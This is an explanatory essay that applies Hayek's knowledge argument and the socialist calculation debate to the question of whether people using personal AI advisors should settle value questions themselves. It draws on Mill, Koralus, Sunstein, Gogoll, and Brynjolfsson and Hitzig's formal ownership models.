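# Hayek's Knowledge Argument and Personal AI Advisors: Should Individuals Settle Value Questions for Themselves?

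## The argument for leaving value questions to individuals with AI advisors

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist and philosopher, worked for decades on how a society can use knowledge that no single person has. In a 1945 essay against central economic planning, he argued that decisions should lie with the people who hold the relevant knowledge, and that market prices let those people coordinate their decisions without anyone directing them. Economists call this his knowledge argument. Some writers now apply it to questions about how to live. They hold that people who think through these questions with the help of their own AI systems would answer them better than one AI or one authority could answer them for everyone.

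### Value questions and intent-aligned AI

A value question is about what is good, right or worth pursuing, as opposed to how to get it. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give up a well-paid job to look after her ageing father. The price of a live-in carer, the likely course of his illness and her chance of getting the job back are matters of fact that somebody who knows enough can tell her. Even with all the facts, she would still face the value questions of what she owes him and how much of her own ambition she may fairly keep.

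Whether an AI leaves such questions to her depends on what it is trying to do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. A system can meet this definition and still fail. In his post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano counts an assistant as aligned even if it sets out to buy apples for someone who turns out not to want them. An aligned AI can also make moral and psychological errors. It would also try to help the person clarify their own preferences, as far as they want that help.

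An intent-aligned AI does not act on values of its own. If the daughter asks about her father, it can lay out the considerations, describe how other families have managed, and point out that two things she has said conflict. It has no verdict about filial duty to impose on her. An AI built to act on a moral theory, by contrast, might steer her towards whatever the theory required. A personal AI advisor is an intent-aligned AI that helps one person think and decide, in that person's service. AI-assisted reflection is working out one's own values with the help of such an advisor.

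Intent alignment does not determine whether individuals or a government give an AI its instructions, though. An AI that serves a government would try to do what the government wants, which might be to answer value questions for the whole population.

Value questions could be settled in at least two ways. In the first, a central planner, human or AI, decides for everyone how to live and shapes services, advice and rules to match. The planner may consult people first, perhaps at length. In the second, each person reaches an answer through AI-assisted reflection, and the answers may differ. Hayek made the same distinction for economies. He wrote that everybody plans, and that the dispute is over whether one authority does it or many separate people do. He also mentioned a halfway house, the delegation of planning to organised industries, which he equated with monopoly. Its nearest counterpart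 for AI would be a few companies whose models advise nearly everyone.

### The socialist calculation debate

Hayek's essay came late in a debate that his mentor, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, had started 25 years earlier. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) asked whether a state that owned every factory, mine and railway could run them rationally. He argued that even if its officials knew exactly which goods people needed most, they could not work out the cheapest way to make them. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) summarize his reasoning in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*. Without private property in the means of production, he reasoned, there is no market for them, and so there are no prices that reflect how scarce they are. Nobody can make the calculation without those prices.

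Mises's example is a new railway. To decide whether to build it, officials must weigh the savings on transport against the labour, iron, coal and machinery the line would use up, and they can compare these only in money. He accepted that money does not measure everything. A man working out the profit on a waterworks cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, and the same is true of health and honour. Mises thought this did little harm, because people judge such goods directly, without calculation.

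Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied with *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), and Abba Lerner argued along similar lines. Lange suggested that socialist planners put up a statue of Mises in gratitude for making them face the problem. Jacek Kochanowicz explains Lange's scheme in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Consumers buy what they like, and a central planning board sets the prices of all inputs. Managers must choose the methods that minimise cost and produce up to the point where the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board raises the price of a good when it runs short and lowers it when stocks pile up. Lange also expected more equal incomes and better long-term investment than capitalism had delivered.

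For some decades many economists thought that Lange had won. The American economist Robert Heilbroner, who had thought so as a student in the 1930s, conceded in 1990 that Mises had been right. Boettke and colleagues, who side with Mises and Hayek, quote him and also describe several economists who have reopened the debate since 2010.

In their debate, Mises and Lange both left it to consumers to say what they wanted, and neither proposed that the planning board should work out what people ought to want. They disagreed about means, such as which factories and materials to use and how much coal.

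### Hayek's essay and the price of tin

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. He argued that the "data" a planner would need are never given to a single mind. They exist as dispersed knowledge, in fragments held by many people. If a planner did have all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, only a problem of pure logic would remain.

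Hayek accepted that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a machine that stands idle half the week, a shipper who makes his living from half-empty voyages, and an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this month. Statistics cannot give a planner this knowledge, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. So the planner has to leave the decision to the "man on the spot".

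Interpretations differ on how far this went beyond Mises. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* credits Hayek with going further by arguing that planners would lack the information even if everyone in a socialist economy had every incentive to work well. Boettke and colleagues read Mises's objection as already being about knowledge.

The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the world. Prices are Hayek's solution to this problem, and he explains them with the example of tin. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of supply disappears. The few people who know which of these happened compete for the available tin, and its price rises. A distant manufacturer who has heard nothing about it finds tin more expensive and uses less of it, or switches to a substitute. The substitute then becomes more expensive, and its users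 economise too. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, which is the right response, though hardly any of them know why tin became scarce.

A price signal is a price understood as a summary of what many people know and want. The manufacturer learns only the price, not everything the mine owner knows, and that is enough for his purposes. Nobody has to write a report to a ministry, and people's knowledge affects the price when they buy or sell, even if they could not have put that knowledge into a report. Hayek did not claim that the result is perfect, and he even allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have found the same solution.

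Hayek later described competition as a discovery procedure that brings out facts nobody knew beforehand, much as a race shows who is fastest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* takes this further, in what it offers as a charitable reconstruction, acknowledging that he may never have said it explicitly. On this reading, the information a planner lacks does not exist until people choose. For example, buyers who think a product is overpriced stay at home. When they see it sell quickly, some of them discover that they would rather pay the price than go without, which a survey taken the week before could not have recorded.

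### The argument applied to values

Carried over from economic decisions to decisions about how to live, the argument has five premises.

1. The knowledge relevant to a person's values is dispersed, and part of it is tacit: the person uses it but cannot fully put it into words.
2. Nobody can pass this knowledge whole to a centre.
3. Whoever holds the knowledge that a decision turns on should make the decision.
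4. A personal AI advisor adds general knowledge without moving the decision away from the person.
5. Many separate choices let people learn from one another.

The conclusion is that individuals with AI advisors should settle value questions about their own lives, and that they would generally do so better than a central planner.

No single classic text makes this argument. Its first three premises adapt Hayek's essay, and two passages there suggest the adaptation. In one he describes the economic problem as the use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". In the other he says that the problem also arises outside economics, with language and most of our cultural inheritance. The closest modern statement is the Cosmos Institute's essay *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI*, which is about how AI could help people deliberate well about their purposes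 when nobody can know those purposes in advance. It combines Hayek's ideas with Michael Polanyi's work on tacit knowledge and John Stuart Mill's argument that, because people are so often wrong, a society should let rival opinions challenge one another. Philipp Koralus makes a related argument against AI that nudges people.

The Cosmos essay, which lists Wilhelm von Humboldt among its sources on autonomy, also draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who found in the townships of New England that people who run their own affairs get better at it. This would be a reason to leave choices to individuals even if a central planner knew all the right answers, because people who only received the answers would lose the capacity to choose. The five premises concern knowledge and do not depend on this argument.

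The daughter's case makes the first premise plausible. She knows how her father behaves with strangers in the house and what he once said about his own mother's last years. She might recognise a bad arrangement on sight without being able to explain what was wrong with it. The Cosmos Institute quotes Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". But Hayek's examples concern facts. A shipper who is wrong about an empty hold loses money and soon finds out, whereas someone can be wrong about a duty for a lifetime without finding out. It takes philosophical argument to show whether intimate knowledge like the daughter's helps to answer a value question or only helps to apply an answer that came from elsewhere.

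The second premise rests on at least three grounds of unequal strength. Hayek argued that statistics strip out the detail. Polanyi's point is that some knowledge never gets put into words. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading of Hayek, some of the knowledge does not exist until the person chooses. A central AI that could hold a long conversation with every citizen would escape the objection about statistics, and by watching what people do it might escape some of the objection about tacit knowledge, but it could not collect knowledge that does not yet exist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think powerful AI will make local knowledge transferable. Formal models test the premise by working out how that would affect the case for dispersed decisions. The debate over superhuman AI concerns whether the premise holds for knowledge of one's own values.

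Hayek stated the third premise with a qualification that later summaries tend to drop. He wrote that a person's special knowledge can be used only if the decisions are left to that person "or are made with his active coöperation". A planner who consulted people closely enough might meet the second condition. Models and simulations can show when handing over the decision works better than consulting. Welfare economics raises a different doubt about externalities, the costs or benefits of a choice that fall on people who did not make it. The daughter's decision will affect her father, as well as the brother who has to step in if she keeps her job. Even though she knows the most about her own values, she may not give theirs due weight.

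In the fourth premise, the AI takes over the role that Hayek gave to prices and, in part, to experts. He thought knowledge and decisions could be brought together either by sending everyone's knowledge to a central authority or by giving individuals the additional knowledge they need. A personal advisor does the second. It can give the daughter the medicine, the employment law and the arguments of moral philosophers, while she supplies the rest. This assumes that she still makes the decision herself. The Cosmos Institute itself worries about AI becoming an "autocomplete for life", with people handing over one small choice after another until they have little practice in judging for themselves. Experiments on people who receive AI advice test this assumption most directly, while usage records and surveys show what people ask their advisors for and how much of the deciding they want to keep.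 Market theory offers another test, because advice on how to live may be a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it.

Ways of life have no market price, so in the fifth premise people learn by seeing how others live, copying what seems to go well and dropping what does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Hayek the view that the freedom of a few to try something new often matters more to the rest than their own freedom to do the familiar thing. The Cosmos Institute adds that a central project runs fewer experiments at once and, when it fails, fails completely. This kind of learning works only if people choose independently. If millions of people consult the same model, their judgements may be correlated, meaning that they err together because they share a source, and a thousand similar lives then carry little more information than one. Experiments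 on traders who each hold a piece of private information show when scattered knowledge combines, but those traders have a price to watch. Historical cases in which some people or places changed their moral practice before others are closer to what the premise describes, since they involved no price and their results sometimes took generations to appear.

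## Whether an argument about prices carries over to values

The knowledge in Hayek's essay is knowledge of facts, so his argument carries over to value questions only if people also know something about what is good or right, at least in their own lives, that a central planner doesn't. They may know their circumstances better than a planner could, or what a way of life is like from the inside, or what happens when they try it. Some of these kinds of knowledge support the argument better than others.

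### What people know about their own lives

The daughter knows about her father's bad nights, her savings and her brother's temper. This is the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind, and it matters because one principle can lead to different answers in different families. A duty to keep a parent safe may mean moving in with one father and hiring a nurse for another. But these facts do not establish the duty. A planner who had the right principle could ask her for the facts, and she could report most of them. So her knowledge is a good reason to let her decide how a principle applies to her family, but only a weak reason to let her choose the principle.

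Knowing what a life is like to live comes closer to knowing its value. Someone who has nursed a parent for six years knows how far the closeness made up for the tedium. That knowledge bears directly on whether those years were well spent, and she may find it hard to put into words. But people have it only about lives they have already led, and the daughter has never been a carer. A centre that had listened to ten thousand carers might know more about caring than she does, though less about how it would suit her. On this point she has as much reason to talk to former carers as to trust her own judgement.

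The knowledge people gain by trying something is the hardest for a centre to collect. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang for the idea that people partly discover their values and reasons by making decisions. The daughter might take her father in for a month and find that she no longer misses the office. If she had never cared much for the office, a perceptive friend could have told her so. If the month changed what she wanted, the preference did not exist beforehand, which is one reply to the claim that a superhuman AI could answer for her. But people can also learn from a life they did not choose, as a conscript learns what the army is like. A planner who assigned people to ways of life would lose only the knowledge that depends on choice, such as whether they would stay once they were free to leave.

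### Why Hayek left ends to individuals

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek wrote about ends as well as means. He argued that a government running the whole economy by one plan would need "a complete ethical code" to rank people's needs against one another. He pointed out that no such code exists. People choose between competing values all the time without one and do not miss it, because they have no need to agree. He thought that shared moral rules had grown fewer and more general as civilisation advanced, until they mostly marked the limits within which people could do as they liked.

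He also argued that no one could write the code. Scales of value exist only in individual minds, and nobody, however selfless, can imagine more than a small part of what other people need, so every scale is incomplete. A parliament could not settle the values and leave the technical details to experts, because planners discover conflicts between needs as they work and create their code with each decision. He compared a people that votes for planning without agreeing on its goals to a group that commits to a journey before agreeing where to go.

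From this Hayek concluded that individuals, within limits, should be the ultimate judges of their own ends. That gives them the final say, but it is no evidence that they use it well, since a scale of values can be bad as well as partial. His objection would apply to a central AI that decided how everyone should live, because people disagree about ends and the AI would have to overrule some of them. But the objection has more to do with disagreement and power than with knowledge, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that most people answer value questions poorly.

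In a later book, *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek (1960) rested the case for individual freedom chiefly on ignorance. He argued that everyone is ignorant of most of what achieving their aims depends on, the wise nearly as much as the foolish. He thought there would be little case for liberty if omniscient people existed who knew our future wants as well as our present ones. Because no one knows this much, people have to rely on many independent efforts to produce "what we shall want when we see it". He applied this to ideals too, arguing that a society that merely put its current ideas into effect would stop improving, because experience keeps changing people's minds.

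The blogger sakimarquis makes the same point about AI in *What do we want AI to align to?* A model aligned with the values of a few hundred years ago would seem bizarre today, and a model fixed to today's values would presumably look as odd later, since nobody can build in the moral effect of discoveries not yet made.

Hayek also described how moral rules improve. People learn by imitating those who have done better, and they take their cues from prices or from "expressions of moral or aesthetic esteem". Most people keep moral rules voluntarily, so someone with a strong enough reason can break one and accept the disapproval. If things go well, others may follow and the rule shifts. Rules enforced by police leave much less room for this. So when Hayek wrote about morals, he already had a substitute for prices in mind, namely other people's approval and disapproval.

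### Inherited rules and the people who question them

Hayek's work offers awkward support to anyone who wants the whole population to think through its values. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he counted habits, emotional attitudes and institutions as a form of knowledge. They developed as people dropped conduct that worked less well, and people follow them without knowing why they work. He accepted that some outlive their usefulness. But he sided with the British thinkers who saw civilisation as the result of trial and error, against a French tradition that supposed human beings had the intellect and morals to design it from the start. He blamed the rise of collectivist ideologies largely on mistaken ideas about human reason, according to *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs*, an essay on the Intercollegiate Studies Institute's website. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he rejected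 the assumption that there can be moral standards without moral discipline.

Hayek went furthest in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He placed morality between instinct and reason, as something people learn and pass on but nobody invented. He thought intellectuals who would keep only the rules they could justify were endangering the rules that large societies live by.

AI-assisted reflection may encourage this. Suppose the advisor asks the daughter why she thinks she owes her father care. If she has no answer, she may conclude that the duty was only a habit. On Hayek's account, a good rule can fail this test because people may not remember, or may never have known, what it was good for. Such questioning is biased against tacit knowledge, which the argument's first premise relies on.

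The conflict is less sharp for one person than for a society. Hayek distrusted people who wanted to redesign morals for everyone, and his account of moral change depends on individuals who depart from a rule at their own risk. A daughter who decides that she owes her father weekly visits but not her career is one such person. The danger arises if millions of people ask similar advisors the same question within a few years and drop the same rule together. Nobody would have ordered the change, but few families would still follow the old rule, so there would be little to compare the new one with.

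John Stuart Mill had more confidence in reflection than Hayek did. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued for "experiments of living," in which people would be free to try different ways of life, short of harming others, so that practice could show what each was worth. He took custom seriously as evidence of what experience had taught other people, but he noted that their experience might have been narrow or misread, or might not apply to someone with a different character. He also thought that people who follow a custom merely because it is customary get no practice in judging. Mill's experimenters know that they are experimenting and can compare results, whereas Hayek thought most useful variation comes from people doing familiar things in changed conditions, with no theory of what they are doing. People who reflect with an AI advisor are closer to Mill's experimenters, so Hayek's work supports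 less of the argument than its proponents may think.

### Koralus and Sunstein on nudging

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, comes to the question from a public policy dispute about nudges, which change what people do without changing their options. The standard example is an employer who enrols all staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out, so an employee who never reads the form ends up with a pension.

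The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging with the economist Richard Thaler, defends it in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), from which Koralus quotes at length. Sunstein argues that people always choose within some choice architecture, his term for the setting that influences what they pick. A form, for example, must enrol people by default, leave them out by default or make them decide. Since some influence is unavoidable, he sees no point in objecting to influence as such. He thinks many nudges are defensible and some obligatory, provided that officials are open about them, avoid manipulation and do not use them for illicit ends such as entrenching the government. He treats arrangements that nobody designed like those that somebody did, and counts even a steep hill or a sunny day as choice architecture. He allows that old traditions may be trustworthy because they have lasted,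 but he does not think that spontaneous orders promote welfare, autonomy, dignity or self-government.

If Sunstein is right, an AI that steers people towards good lives differs only in quality from the jumble of influences they already live under. Koralus replies that Sunstein stretches his terms too far, and that one might as well call the Amazon rainforest garden architecture and conclude that garden architecture is inevitable. Rewording a question often makes little difference to the answers, and some researchers have found no remaining evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results. Sunstein also doubts that the distinction between acting and failing to act is coherent. Koralus answers that a government has to draw that distinction, whatever holds for private morality, because a liberal state must leave alone many things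 it could have stopped.

Koralus then makes a more Hayekian objection. He points to markets and science as examples of decentralised adaptive learning, in which many people respond to their own surroundings and to one another, and errors come to light without anyone being in charge. He thinks the capacity to adapt matters more in the long run than the results at any given moment. On this view, someone judging a default should ask both whether it is a good choice today and whether it leaves people better or worse at coping with change.

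Koralus applies this to pensions. Until the 1990s, employees in Europe and the United States could commonly expect a pension tied to their salary, and they did well by accepting what they were given. Then reforms left more of the planning to them, and that habit no longer worked well. Koralus thinks the old schemes had probably made people worse at planning, and that enrolling them in a new scheme by default might do the same, even if it seems reasonable. Default plans also put a great deal of money into index funds, which some economists regard as a risk to financial stability, and he mentions the possibility that privately owned AI companies will one day capture much of the economy and leave index funds behind. He does not predict any of this, but uses it to show that a default depends on assumptions about the world that may go out of date.

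The pension case illustrates the worry but is weak evidence for it. Koralus has no measurements showing that default enrolment makes people worse at financial planning, and a person who retires without savings has gained little from the chance to learn. People enrolled by default can also still think for themselves, though few do.

His case is stronger about AI. Warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people who lack self-control and a larger one on people who do not need them. Sunstein has suggested that AI could fix such mismatches by fitting nudges to individuals. Koralus asks who would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked. If nobody would, personalised nudges need an AI that someone else controls. That controller would also be hard to hold to account, because people who get different nudges have no shared experience to complain about. And the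 more people rely on a system with a fixed model of cause and effect to understand the world, the fewer chances they have to find out that the model is wrong. These points apply to a central AI that answers value questions by quiet steering. Most of them would not apply to a public body that gave its advice openly, with reasons.

### An advisor modelled on a philosophy tutor

Koralus's alternative starts from the difference between rhetoric and philosophy. Rhetoric changes people's views for a purpose, whether or not the new views are true, and he regards the recommendation systems behind social media as automated rhetoric. In philosophy, a good question can change a person's mind and leave the new view her own. His example is a question for someone who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief: if a person glances at a stopped watch at noon and correctly believes that it is noon, does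 that person know the time? Most people decide that the answer is no and give up the definition. It makes no difference who asked the question, because they changed their minds by their own judgment.

Koralus calls the aim of such questioning erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for a question. A judgement is in equilibrium if considering any of an appropriate range of further questions would not change it. Because questioning everything would paralyse people, he wants them to respond to questions that arise and otherwise rely on surroundings in which their easy choices are usually ones they would stand by. A hurried customer on a food delivery app might order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, much as he would after long thought. If the app shows him a banner that accurately lists what is popular today, he may go against his own judgement and order something else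 for fear of missing out, a reason he would reject if he thought about it.

Koralus asks designers to build something like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the central questions on a topic without trying to win them over to a view. Each user would choose which communities' lists of important questions to draw on. Koralus calls such a list an inquiry complex. The system would need protection against tampering and strong privacy, since people censor themselves when someone may be watching. Users would own and control it, so that no company or government could quietly alter it. It could learn from other people's systems if those people consent, and users could choose among competing advisors and replace parts without losing the rest. Grants from the Cosmos Institute supported the work.

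This makes the argument's fourth premise clearer, but it also lets some influence back in. Koralus says that the tutor's own opinion guides which questions come up, and a tutor can lead a student a long way by choosing the questions. Having many tutors limits this danger, and the competing advisors in his design serve the same purpose. A person can also reach equilibrium without being right. Koralus accepts that tutor and student may both reach it and still disagree, and a consistent fanatic could reach it too. His test can expose views that people hold only because they have not thought them through, but it cannot settle a dispute between two people who have.

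### The missing price signal

Prices and profits do different things in Hayek's economy. Prices coordinate people's plans, as in his example of tin. Profit and loss remove mistakes, since a firm that misjudges what people want eventually runs out of money. Value questions seem to need less coordination, because two neighbours can reach opposite answers about a career without causing a shortage of anything. The lack of profit and loss is more serious, because without them a mistake about a duty can last a lifetime.

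Even in a market, though, nothing checks whether people want the right things. The price of tin rises whether the new use is surgical instruments or souvenir badges. The process starts from consumers' ends, and firms succeed by serving them. So Hayek's mechanism corrects mistakes about supply and about what people will buy, but it doesn't correct their values. Someone who extends the argument to values expects dispersed choice to do something that markets never did in the economists' account.

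Brendan McCord, the founder of the Cosmos Institute, faces this problem in the institute's essay. He lists morals beside markets, language and law as orders that emerged without a designer. He contrasts *taxis*, the Greek word for imposed order, with *cosmos*, order that grows, and wants AI to belong to the second kind. He says growing orders improve because users and resources leave failing approaches for better ones, and that the institutions that use dispersed knowledge well have feedback, freedom to leave and a few general rules. His examples of feedback are profit and loss in markets and peer review in science. He gives no example for morals, although by his own standard the case for dispersed moral choice depends on some form of feedback.

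Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, argues that software firms lack such feedback. His argument is conceptual, though it draws on other researchers' studies of practitioners. Firms have no real prices inside them, but budgets register scarcity and performance figures show where things are going badly. These are partial substitutes for prices in matters of efficiency, and Gogoll finds no counterpart for ethics. A developer may know that a temporary store keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask for its deletion, but no cost appears anywhere in the firm until the harm has happened outside it.

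Letting the developer decide, the usual Hayekian remedy for scattered knowledge, would not be enough either. Gogoll argues that developers have categories for speed, storage and reliability, so they see the 72 hours as a sensible trade-off and never notice a question about privacy. If one does notice, colleagues may treat the concern as outside a developer's competence and pass it to the legal department without the technical detail that made it worrying.

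He puts these losses into a formula. For a decision *d*, let *R(d)* be the set of ethically relevant connections between technical facts and facts about the users, and *U(d)* the ones that reach the decision with enough force to affect it. The gap is

*G(d)* = 1 − |*U(d)*| / |*R(d)*|.

In his invented example, a decision involves ten such connections. Staff somewhere in the firm could see six of them, but they recognise only three. One of the ten influences the outcome, so the gap is 0.9.

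Individuals deciding about their own lives differ from Gogoll's developers in some ways. They have no legal department to pass things to, and much of the knowledge he describes is factual, with privacy and fairness already accepted as aims. But individuals can also fail to recognise an ethical question. A man who works every weekend may call it providing for his family and never see a value question in it, even though he knows every relevant fact. An advisor that suggested another description ("your children might say you are avoiding them") could help him more than one that added information. A central AI could make the same remark. Gogoll's point weakens the simple rule that the person with the knowledge should decide, and it strengthens the case for helping people see what their knowledge means.

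### What could take the place of prices

Regret is the closest thing to a market loss, because it falls on the person who chose. It can extend beyond a single decision. Mill's father had brought him up to devote himself to reforming society for the general happiness. In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalls asking himself, at twenty, whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about. He realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. This was something like a failed test of his theory of value, and he revised the theory. He still believed that happiness is the end of life but came to think that people reach it only by aiming at something else.

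Regret is an unreliable test, though, and it often comes late. The daughter who keeps her job may regret it only after her father has died, and she cannot know whether she would have regretted the other choice more. People also come to terms with what they have, so the absence of regret proves little. And regret mostly reflects how a person's own life turned out, so someone who has treated others badly may feel none.

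Hayek's own answer was imitation, which passes on the results of other people's choices. But imitation favours what is easy to see, and people who can see a neighbour's house and salary may not see his loneliness. Esteem has a worse fault, because the people whose approval counts may be the ones who gain from a bad rule. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued, from the abolition of slavery, that power distorts the moral judgement of those who hold it. In such a society, people who took success and respect as their guide would learn the wrong values.

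Exit is McCord's preferred mechanism. People who leave a religious order, a marriage or a town show that something was wrong with it for them, often before they could explain what. Leaving is a good signal when it is easy to do. Parents of young children cannot leave without great sacrifice, and the father in the daughter's case cannot leave at all, so his dissatisfaction would hardly register. Leaving an advisor is much easier, but it may show only that the advisor said something unwelcome. This is a problem for the market in advisors that Koralus proposes, since flattering advisors may keep more of their users.

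Open argument has the best record as a substitute for prices, because science relies on it. But scientists can also run experiments, which are mostly unavailable in ethics. Koralus observes that philosophers who disagree about the answers often agree about whether a piece of work has addressed the important questions. With such agreement, they can identify an argument that ignores an obvious objection, or a view that its holder keeps only by not thinking about certain cases. Open argument does not lead everyone to the same conclusion, and it favours the articulate, which is a version of Hayek's complaint about reason.

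These substitutes can partly make up for one another's weaknesses. The daughter's advisor could tell her about former carers' regrets, and she could then argue with their reasons, though she would be relying on the advisor to choose a fair sample. No combination of substitutes would force a change the way a loss does, since a loss stops a firm whether or not its owner is convinced. The case for dispersed choice over central choice is therefore only comparative. A central planner has no price signal for values either, and a planner's mistake affects everyone.

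### If there are moral truths

The claim that individuals would answer value questions better than a planner assumes that some answers are better than others. If none were, the case for letting people decide for themselves would have to rest on freedom instead. Whether Hayek's argument carries over to values therefore depends largely on what makes an answer good.

If some answers to value questions are true whatever anyone thinks of them, they resemble scientific knowledge, which Hayek was willing to leave to suitable experts. The daughter's knowledge of her family would still help her apply a moral truth, but it would give her no special insight into what the truth is, and a planner could in principle know it too. This weakens the case for giving each person the last word but strengthens the case for having many independent inquirers. No central authority decides what counts as established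 in science, and Mill's argument about rival opinions works only if opinions can be wrong. A society might leave the search to everyone and still expect most people to defer to the results, as patients do in medicine. But it would need some way to tell that a moral question had been settled, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

Suppose instead that the right answer for a person is whatever she would endorse after reflecting well. Her own responses are then part of the evidence, and an advisor who helps her reflect helps her get the answer right. She can still be mistaken if she is tired, frightened or badly informed. She has an advantage over a planner, but another mind could also predict where her reflection would end. In a footnote to *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek doubted whether one can speak of something being right when nobody knows what is right in the particular case. He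 added that there might still be an answer that would be very valuable if people knew it and widely accepted it.

The daughter's decision probably involves more than one sort of question. Her preferences matter little to whether she may leave her father in a home where the staff neglect him, and other people may see the answer more clearly than she does. An advisor that treated this question as hers to settle would be failing her father. Whether she would rather be remembered as a good surgeon or as a good daughter is much more up to her, and an advisor that gave her preferences little weight there would be taking over her life.

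## Formal models and simulations of central and dispersed decisions

Economists have formalised two premises of the argument: that nobody can convey local knowledge in full to a central decision-maker, and that whoever holds the knowledge should decide. A model cannot show that either premise is true, but it can show what follows if one fails and which other assumptions the conclusion needs. The models below are about production, trade and questions of fact, so applying them to decisions about how to live requires a further argument.

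### A headquarters and two café managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start from a theory of the firm that Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed between 1986 and 1990. The theory concerns who should own an asset when no contract can cover everything that might happen. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers, who each run a café. Under centralised ownership the headquarters owns both cafés, and under decentralised ownership each manager owns her own.

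First the parties agree on who will own what. Then each puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes or building the chain's reputation. Finally they produce together and divide the surplus by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. The managers cannot work with each other without the headquarters.

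Three parties can join in six orders. A manager arrives before the headquarters in three of them and adds only what she could produce alone. She joins the headquarters by itself in one order and arrives last in the other two. Her share therefore gives a weight of one half to what she could do alone, one sixth to what she could do with the headquarters, and one third to what all three could do together. Ownership matters because a manager who owns her café could keep running it if the partnership broke down, so she gets a larger share of whatever her effort brings in and has more reason to make that effort.

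The comparison depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, which is at least 1, measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when it can be used across both cafés instead of one. If a recipe she has perfected is worth 50% more because headquarters can put it on both menus, λ is 1.5. The local autonomy parameter, α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of her effort's value that she could realise with her own café and no headquarters. It is near 1 for a café with its own suppliers and regulars, and near 0 for one that depends on the chain's brand.

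Let *v* be the value of a little more effort by a manager who has the headquarters and one café to work with. The part of her reward that depends on ownership is λ*v*/6 if the headquarters owns the cafés, and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns hers. The part that depends on all three cooperating is the same either way. So central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α.

The headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so when the inequality holds, everyone works harder under central ownership. The first proposition is that central ownership then produces the larger surplus. The inequality requires λ to exceed 1.6 when α is 0.2, while any gain from coordination is enough when α is 0.

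The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not show that the managers should own their cafés. If λ is 1.3 and α is 0.2, for example, the managers work less hard under central ownership but the headquarters works harder, and the chain may still do better if the headquarters' effort matters more.

In this model the three parties always end up cooperating with everything they have. Ownership affects how hard they work beforehand, but not who knows what when a decision comes up. Hayek's shipper should decide because he already knows about the half-empty hold, whereas this manager should own her café because owning it gives her a reason to learn. This reasoning is closer to Tocqueville's point about townships than to Hayek's 1945 essay.

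### Knowledge that cannot change hands

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig bring in Hayek by adding a second kind of asset, each manager's local knowledge. They assume that a café is worth nothing without the knowledge of how to run it. They also assume at first that only the manager can own that knowledge. Economists call such an asset inalienable.

Suppose the headquarters owns both cafés and works with one manager. The other café is useless to them without the manager who knows how to run it, so the gain from coordinating the two cafés does not affect the comparison. The headquarters now has the same incentives whoever owns the cafés, while each manager works harder if she owns hers. The second proposition is that local ownership always produces the larger surplus when knowledge cannot change hands, however large λ is.

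This result has no threshold, but it rests on an extreme assumption. With a good manual, headquarters could probably run a café without its manager, though badly, and the proposition does not cover that case.

The paper gives three ways AI could make local knowledge transferable. AI can make written records searchable, pick up know-how by watching skilled people work, and find patterns nobody had noticed, as in fraud detection. One example is a customer's fondness for peppermint ice cream, which the shopkeeper once knew best and Walmart can now find in its sales data. Once this knowledge is transferable, the headquarters can own both a café and the knowledge that makes it useful, and the test λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

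Transferable knowledge does not by itself favour the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig presented a simpler version of their model at a workshop in September 2025, with a single entrepreneur, a headquarters and no coordination multiplier. In that version, the entrepreneur should own the business when knowledge cannot move. When it can, the best owner depends on whose extra effort is worth more, both in the partnership and alone. The fuller model reaches its stronger conclusion because it gives coordination a value of its own.

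### How much the centre can process

Hayek's planner also had a limited mind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this with a chain of *N* managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* cafés at a time. Cafés beyond that number get no benefit from coordination. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces the larger surplus when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With two managers and a headquarters that can handle both, this reduces to 1 + 3α. Like the first condition, it is sufficient but not necessary.

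In a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1) is 101/99, or about 1.02, so the second factor is about 1.204. If headquarters can process ten cafés, λ must exceed about 12.0, which means that coordination must make a manager's effort about twelve times as valuable. If it can process all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. If coordination doubles the value of effort, the condition holds once headquarters can process 61 cafés.

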